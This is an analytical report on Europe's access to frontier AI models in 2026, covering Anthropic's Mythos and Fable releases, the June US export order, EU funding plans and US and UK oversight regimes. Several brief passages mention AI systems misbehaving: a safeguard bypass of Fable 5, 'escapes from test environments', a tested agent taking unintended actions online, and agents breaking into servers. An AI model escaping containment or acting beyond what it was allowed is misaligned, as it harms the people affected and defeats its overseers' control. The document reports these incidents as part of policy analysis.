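The European Commission can order a company to take a model off the European market, but it cannot make a company release one there. The EU can regulate models because developers want to sell in its market. Access to a model is controlled by the company that holds its weights and by the government whose laws that company must obey, which for most frontier models is the US government. Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that the gap between Europe's power to regulate models and its ability to obtain them will decide its place in the world. In 2026, Europeans went without Anthropic's most capable models twice, first because the company chose who could use them and then because the US government did.

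### How EU bodies missed the first Mythos model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Because attackers could use the same skill, the company did not make the model generally available, but gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations find and fix flaws in their own code. The eleven partners that Anthropic (2026) named at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, are all American. About 40 other organisations got the model, but Anthropic did not name them.

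The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, also had access and published its assessment within a week. EU bodies could not do the same. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico interviewed officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and the German agency had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice but did not answer when asked whether it had access.

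The Decoder attributes the difference to technical capacity. AISI had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but no comparable testing record, and it had struggled to fill senior posts, partly because EU pay rules made it hard to compete with private employers. Developers worried about leaks have good reason to prefer a laboratory with experience handling such models.

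Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic did not yet have binding obligations under EU law because it had not released the model on the market. The two explanations are compatible. Neither the Commission nor AISI could demand the model, but Anthropic had reasons to want AISI's tests, while the Commission had little to offer in return for access.

Anthropic chose these companies because it wanted partners whose code many others rely on, and most of the largest software companies are American. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reasoning does not explain why Anthropic left out public agencies that help protect hospitals and power grids.

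In May Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. OpenAI used the opportunity to present itself as more cooperative. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with Brussels, wrote to offer the Commission access to a new model with similar capabilities. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

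Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before then. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. ENISA still did not have the model because the EU was not yet ready to receive it. Officials were negotiating how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

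### The order of 12 June

By then, Anthropic had launched two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which builds on Mythos but has safeguards against misuse, was available to the public.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Export controls usually restrict the shipment of goods and technology abroad, but this directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

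Most of what is known about the reason comes from Anthropic, and the government might describe the danger differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to Anthropic, the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic objected that the order did not follow a clear legal procedure based on technical facts, but it did not object to the government having a power to block unsafe models.

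The US order ended on 30 June, after 18 days. AISI's good testing record had won it early access from a company, and it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. This did not protect Britain from the order, which treated British citizens like all other foreigners.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Months later, in a speech in Paris on 4 December, European Central Bank vice-president Boris Vujčić cited the shutdown as an example of the risk of relying on foreign suppliers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

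By September, ENISA had the model access it had sought since spring. A Commission spokesperson said on 10 September that Anthropic had given the agency access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI had already provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, and ENISA also had access to GPT-6-Astra.

### Who withheld the models

| Period in 2026 | What Europeans lacked | Who decided | Role of EU law |
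|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mythos Preview, for EU bodies | Anthropic | No visible role in withholding it |
| Early June | Mythos Preview, offered to ENISA but not yet delivered | Anthropic and EU officials, who were negotiating terms | No visible role |
| 12 to 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, for foreigners; Anthropic, for everyone else | None |
| July to early September | Mythos 5, for ENISA | Anthropic, in talks with the Commission | New powers may have helped the EU |

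European regulation does not explain any of these gaps well. In April Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview to the American public either. OpenAI was subject to the same AI Act and had signed the same Code of Practice, yet it offered the Commission a comparable model in May. The June order restricted access by nationality, so it would have cut off a German engineer even without the AI Act.

A weaker version of the argument is harder to rule out. Giving Mythos Preview to a company in Munich might have counted as placing it on the EU market, and a cautious lawyer could have advised Anthropic to wait. But Anthropic cited the danger of misuse as its reason, and it offered the model to ENISA in June even though European law had not changed.

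EU law may have improved access. From 2 August the Commission could demand a model to check compliance, and ENISA received Mythos 5 less than six weeks later. The timing is only weak evidence, because Anthropic had first offered access two months before those powers began. The powers are also meant for inspection by the AI Office, whereas ENISA wants to use a model to find flaws in European systems. Neither the powers nor ENISA's arrangement gives an ordinary European company a right to buy access.

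### Self-sufficiency and assured access

Technological sovereignty can mean self-sufficiency, where Europe makes critical technology itself, or assured access, where Europe can keep using the technology even if a foreign government or company would prefer that it didn't. Participants in the European debate often switch between the two meanings without saying so.

To be self-sufficient, a hypothetical Spanish hospital group that uses an American model to summarise patient records would have to switch to a European model, preferably on European chips. To have assured access, it could keep the American model if it had a binding guarantee of supply or could switch within a day to an adequate alternative. A policy can achieve one of these goals without the other. With a second American supplier, the group could have coped with the loss of Fable 5 in June, but it would be no closer to self-sufficiency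 and would still be exposed to an order covering every American developer.

Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy takes the second view. He told the Science Media Center that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during geopolitical conflicts, which does not require self-sufficiency. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech* asks whether Europe needs to stop using American technology or only to know that it can. The Commission applied some of this reasoning in April, when it awarded cloud computing contracts worth up to €180 million to four European providers. It wanted several suppliers so that losing one would do less harm.

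Access can also depend on political strength. EU law professor Alberto Alemanno points out that Canada, Japan and South Korea have the same problem as Europe, and suggests alliances that might include protection for supply chains (*Alberto Alemanno*, IEP Bocconi, 2026). Such an alliance could offer Washington or a developer a larger market than any member could alone. But its members could share a frontier model only if one of them had built it or persuaded its owner to supply it.

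### Build models or bargain for them

Responding to the June order, several researchers in Germany and Britain agreed that Europe had a problem but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that American models can disappear at any time, sometimes for reasons outsiders don't understand, so Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants European countries to work together on large models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. She calls this an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft manufacturer that European countries jointly created to compete with American ones. She thinks waiting would leave Europe with almost no influence over how the technology develops.

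Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe Europe can produce rivals to Mythos or Fable 5, even with more money. He would have Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

Europe faces large obstacles to building models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind in the previous two years, and that Europe lacked both large data centres and the electricity to run them. He added that German power generation had dropped to its 1985 level. A Commission report from June found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China (cited in McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

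Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several successful developers, not just one, because it cannot count on companies to keep publishing their models' weights. A hospital can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but the next version may never be public. This matters because the cheapest protection against an American shutdown may be a Chinese model. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, describes open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. A European government that adopted them would replace one foreign dependence with another, although nobody in Beijing could switch off the copies already in Europe.

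A contract with Anthropic under Röttger's plan would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because the company had to obey the US government, though it might have provided compensation or an alternative model. Only the US government could guarantee access, and the EU has asked it to. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, travelled to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. According to Reiners, Viola's main request was for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, which he did not get.

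The EU had some leverage in those talks, since advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. It seems to have used it to protect exports. France dropped its objection to Pax Silica after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on such machines. A threat to withhold the machines would be more credible than most, but withholding them would hurt ASML and could reduce the supply of chips that European data centres need.

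Reiners himself thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. He sees the June order as a hasty reaction to a supposed jailbreak, made with the only legal tool available, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. He is probably right that the order was not aimed at Europe, but for a business that depends on the model, an accidental shutdown is as disruptive as a deliberate one. Reiners also says that American controls have only tightened since the G7 summit in mid-June, when leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", though the government lifted this order two weeks after the summit.

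The damage from a shutdown depends on the available alternatives. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already repairing security flaws with less advanced models, and that the lack of Mythos was no "doomsday". His point is strongest while companies use AI as an extra tool. Geiping expects a shutdown to become more damaging as they build their daily processes around strong models.

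### The July Action Plan

A week after the order ended, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the plan, dated 7 July, the Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier models. The plan pursues both kinds of sovereignty, seeking to secure access to foreign models for cybersecurity and to develop European ones.

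By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" on access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It will propose criteria for which European organisations should get access, security conditions those organisations should meet, and a common procedure for developers to follow. It will also set out what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. Separately, the Commission will consider buying access jointly with member states.

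The Blueprint will not create new duties for developers and cannot bind the US government, but it might have helped in early June, when Anthropic and EU officials had to negotiate security terms for ENISA without an agreed template. Meanwhile, Anthropic now lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and existing Glasswing members will move into one of these levels. This is more open than an invitation-only system, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

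The plan also responds to the comparison with AISI by acknowledging that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and by promising a European testing capacity in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a separate platform by the end of 2026, where public bodies and critical infrastructure operators can try models on simulated networks. Participants must arrange their own access to the models, so the platform will be of little use to organisations that no developer has given access.

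The plan lists several programmes to support European models. The EUROPA consortium has won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and will receive time on EU supercomputers to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission is also funding a network of research laboratories and working with France and Germany on a joint "European Frontier AI Initiative". The plan doesn't give the cost of any of these programmes, but it does give a figure of €200 million for research on AI in cybersecurity by the end of the EU's current budget in 2027. It also mentions €100 million for young defence technology companies, some of which work on AI or cybersecurity.

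The same document says that a sovereign frontier capability would require "hundreds of billions" of euros, only partly from public funds.

### Money for computing

The largest commitment is to data centres. On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. It hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract another €20 billion from private investors. The EU would provide half the public share, and member states would match it. The conditions in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) show how the EU's half divides:

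| Type of site | Number | EU money in phase one | EU money in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | up to 4 | €0.4 billion | €1.6 billion |
| Larger | up to 3 | €0.6 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Total | up to 7 | €1 billion | €4 billion |

Only the first phase has firm funding, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not agreed on. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, likewise puts the committed sum at about €1 billion.

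The phasing also affects the size of the sites. News reports described each gigafactory as having at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as the largest EU centre today. In the first phase, however, a smaller site needs only as many as the most powerful of the 19 "AI factories", computing centres that the EU already supports. The larger sites should reach up to twice that number. The big increase comes in a later phase, which has no secure funding.

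Even at full size, the gigafactories would be modest by American standards. An advanced chip uses roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so seven sites with 100,000 chips each would need about 1 to 1.4 gigawatts. Al Bayan reports that two American data centre sites will have 2.4 gigawatts between them by the end of 2026, more than the one or two gigawatts in all of Europe.

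The project is also late. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, now gives 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. The deadlines moved because some governments needed more time to approve their share. In Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, Henna Virkkunen calls the delay very regrettable but points out that an earlier call for interest drew 77 proposals when the Commission had expected four or five.

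However, three participants in the bidding described growing scepticism in the industry, according to Fakti.bg. They doubted that enough European companies would rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement that sites divide their capacity equally between training and running models, when about 70% of current demand is for running them. The public money pays only for chips, so investors must cover buildings, staff and electricity.

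The chips will still be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. This leaves Europe dependent, but less immediately than when it rents a model from an American company. Chips already installed in Finland or Spain keep working when Washington bans new exports, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day the order arrived.

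### Whether the sums match the aim

The funding falls far short of what self-sufficiency would require. The EU's firm funding for the first phase of gigafactories and the two sums in the Action Plan total about €1.3 billion. The Commission described a need for "hundreds of billions", which must mean at least €200 billion, so this is less than 1% of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out national spending, research programmes without a published budget and the private investment that the Commission expects to supply most of the money. But even the full €30 billion for gigafactories would be only 15% of the €200 billion minimum.

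The Commission responded further on 25 November by proposing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to buy stakes in European technology companies. Virkkunen gave a target of €50 billion and hoped that total investment could eventually reach €400 billion to €500 billion, enough to be relevant to the sum in the Action Plan. TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund* notes that the Commission has not yet allocated a budget. The fund would also have to cover quantum computing, cybersecurity and other fields, and it is expected to start only by 2028.

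Private investors have so far put their money outside Europe. Mediafax's *Europa versus SUA și China* reports, citing the investment firm Atomico, that the United States invested five times as much in AI in the first nine months of 2026 as Europe had in a decade. A public fund can reduce investors' risk, but it does not by itself provide cheap electricity, experienced researchers or customers.

On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and chairman of Siemens, proposed a different emphasis, advising the EU to concentrate on using AI in fields where it is already strong, such as manufacturing and engineering. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports that he counted 59 leading models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. Snabe also wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing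 to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030, which Al Bayan puts at 36 gigawatts. The seven gigafactories would supply at most about 4% of that. His report is advisory, and the Commission has not adopted its targets.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the report with him and warned that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others" (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). The planned spending is more reasonable if the aim is to reduce that risk rather than to match the American laboratories. Enough European computing to run a good open model would let hospitals and power companies keep working through another shutdown, even if the model were a year behind the best. Europe would still need consent from Washington and from either Anthropic or OpenAI to give ENISA the newest tool for finding security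 flaws.

Snabe gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The EU expects to choose the first gigafactories around the start of 2027 and allows them up to 18 months from signature to begin operating, so some may open after his deadline.

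## How the United States and the United Kingdom oversee frontier AI

The American and British governments both examine frontier models before the public can use them, and they do so by agreement with the developers. Neither country has a national law that obliges a company to hand over a model for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still tested Anthropic's first Mythos model months before any EU body had access to one. Four questions make it easier to compare these arrangements with the EU's:

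- Who may examine a model before its release?
- Can the developer refuse?
- What happens if the examiners find a danger?
- Which dangers count?

### American policy from 2023 to June 2026

In July 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from the leading American developers. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the administration knew pledges alone would not be enough (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026). In October Biden therefore issued an executive order, a presidential instruction that needs no vote in Congress. He used a Korean War law on industrial production to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies did not need permission to release a model.

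President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The small testing institute that Biden had set up in the Commerce Department remained, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It works through agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Sanger calls the institute a "bit player" and its British counterpart far larger and more powerful.

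Current federal policy is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gives security agencies the main role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's electronic intelligence service) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop classified tests that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The institute that houses CAISI is only one of several bodies the agencies must consult.

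Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them. But a developer then has to ask the government whether its model will be covered, whereas under the EU's computing threshold it can usually work this out in advance.

Under the order, a participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". With a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, the government would get access before those partners. News reports often describe the period instead as the 30 days before the public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

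The order also invites developers to work with the government to choose those partners. This matters to Europeans because a bank in Frankfurt or an agency such as ENISA may hope to be among them.

Trump ruled out going further, and nothing in the relevant section of his June order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment. That overlooks CAISI's agreements of the previous month, though the order did bring in agencies with far more money and classified information than CAISI has. Another law firm, McDermott, describes the change well in the title of its commentary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

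### The unpublished framework

Trump gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. A White House official told Semafor that they finished by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Two days later, an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the White House went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini, whose sources called the document a "current draft", was told there were no plans to publish it. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

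Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the US cannot regulate such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company that has not seen the terms must decide whether to hand over its most valuable product without knowing how long the review will take or who will see the results.

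There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, but it doesn't extend to the procedure, including who decides, how quickly, and what a company can do if it disagrees. Outsiders can only infer the procedure from past reviews. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble these reviews.

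### Can an American developer say no?

Under the June order, a developer can refuse without penalty, and the government gains no power to block a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, however, his government used export controls under another law to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Officials then worked with the company on security before the models returned.

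Export controls are a crude tool for this purpose because they restrict foreigners and do not directly address a danger from American users. But every developer now knows the government is willing to use them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is cooperating willingly or out of fear. This makes it difficult to say how voluntary the American system is.

The order mostly deals with dangerous models by protecting their potential targets. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. That makes sense for hacking, where a repair can remove the danger, but it would not help much with a model that could design a pathogen.

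### The September Accord and the task force

After the summer's escapes from test environments, Trump turned to promises from companies. On 29 September, executives of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division) signed a one-page agreement with the government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by its board. The controls should address cyber, biological and chemical threats, so the Accord covers more dangers than the June order. According to Sanger, the companies also promised to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm, which the 2023 pledges did not include.

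Trump called the principles "morally binding", and they may also have some legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly welcomes the Accord, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise. This would work only for promises specific enough to break, so a company could avoid punishment by promising little and keeping its word. Each company also chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute points out that the document doesn't specify when the government may intervene or with what tools.

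On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents.) Within two weeks it had told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group's charter includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force's report is due in February 2027.

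Clayton's language is much tougher than the Accord's. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for it, and he confirms that the task force is considering mandatory reporting. However, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that in November the group urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents. Such protection would encourage honest reports from companies that have noticed a problem and are worried about a fine, but it would have less effect on companies that expect nobody to find out.

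### Binding laws in California and New York

Two states have the firmest American rules. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

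SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with mass-casualty weapons, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it probably does not cover an agent that breaks into another company's server and copies some files. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

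New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates a supervisory office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's first version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the removal of that provision from the final law.

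Neither state examines models before release or can block their release, but California may go further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, one of which creates a state register of them. On 18 November he published recommendations from a panel of four experts, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and release. It could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

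CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a last resort against companies that refuse to contain a system. The panel would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and might have officials assign auditors instead of the companies doing so. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them.

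These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. But in the same week, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Such lawsuits need no AI-specific statute, although they can begin only after the damage has occurred.

### The federal attempt to override the states

Developers would prefer one national rule to a different law in each state, and the Trump administration has tried to remove the state laws before agreeing on a replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

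In December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and other agencies to look at withholding some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. The order could not itself repeal a state law, which only Congress can override or a court strike down. When CalMatters reported on Newsom's proposals in November 2026, the 15-day reporting rule was still the one the panel wanted to tighten.

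Some bills in Congress would tighten federal oversight of AI, while others would loosen it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. According to the Cato Institute, other proposals resemble the Accord and would have independent auditors check companies' own safety processes.

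In November, CalMatters still described a lack of federal AI rules. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill passed, the US would control model releases more strictly than the EU, which does not require developers to pass an official test before selling a model.

### How Britain tests models by agreement

Britain's main examiner of frontier AI is AISI, which the government founded in 2023. Under voluntary agreements, developers give it access to models before release. Its staff measure what a model can do and how easily they can get around its safeguards. They share their findings with ministers and with the developer, which can then fix problems.

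AISI also repeats its tests on successive models, which shows how quickly abilities are growing. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a September statement to Parliament, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend. A government can use such figures to prepare its defences even if it cannot control the next model's release.

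If AISI finds a danger, it can warn the company and the government, but it cannot order a repair or delay a release. Because it has no statutory list of dangers, it can shift its focus from biological weapons to runaway agents as the evidence changes. But this flexibility also leaves developers unsure exactly what level of risk the British government would consider unacceptable.

The institute had its own safety failure during the summer, when an agent it was testing, with internet access deliberately enabled, took actions its operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and begun to tighten its controls on internet access and monitoring. Developers asked to share unreleased models will reasonably want to know how securely the institute can keep them.

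### The frontier AI bill that never came

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation", but it never introduced a bill.

In December 2025 a member of Parliament called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill in that session either (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In a June 2026 debate, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked the government about the case for a general AI law. The minister pointed instead to a planned bill on regulation and growth, which would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law might help a British start-up, but it would put no duty on OpenAI.

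Narayan explained the government's reluctance in a written answer of April 2026, saying that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. Financial regulators would supervise AI in banks, for example, and medical regulators AI in hospitals. This approach is close to the EU's original 2021 proposal, and like that proposal it leaves nobody supervising the company that trained the model.

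The incidents of summer 2026 made that gap harder to defend. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), a report by members of both Houses, found problems with existing protections, including in how AI is evaluated before it reaches the market. That month Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

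### Losing access and getting it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested, to approved partners. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the business committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model.

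Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but de Zoete had written that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if the American review of Astra finished early enough for AISI to test the model before release.

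Accounts differ on how much access AISI lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) says that Washington had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US, but the earlier reports describe a request to wait. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to more than Mythos 5.1.

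On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption therefore lasted at most about six weeks if counted from Mythos 5.1, or three weeks if counted from the September releases. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a meeting hosted by King Charles with making it possible. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

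### The measures of 12 October

In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan announced a set of new measures. He opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. The comparison supports funding AISI, but it also works against his position, because the inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none.

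The official summary, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), makes a firm commitment on defence but is much vaguer about regulation. The government will use frontier models to find flaws in its own systems, after two pilots helped identify and fix more than a thousand. Officials will "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a pending law to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They will also "look at" how to identify and report near misses, and work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

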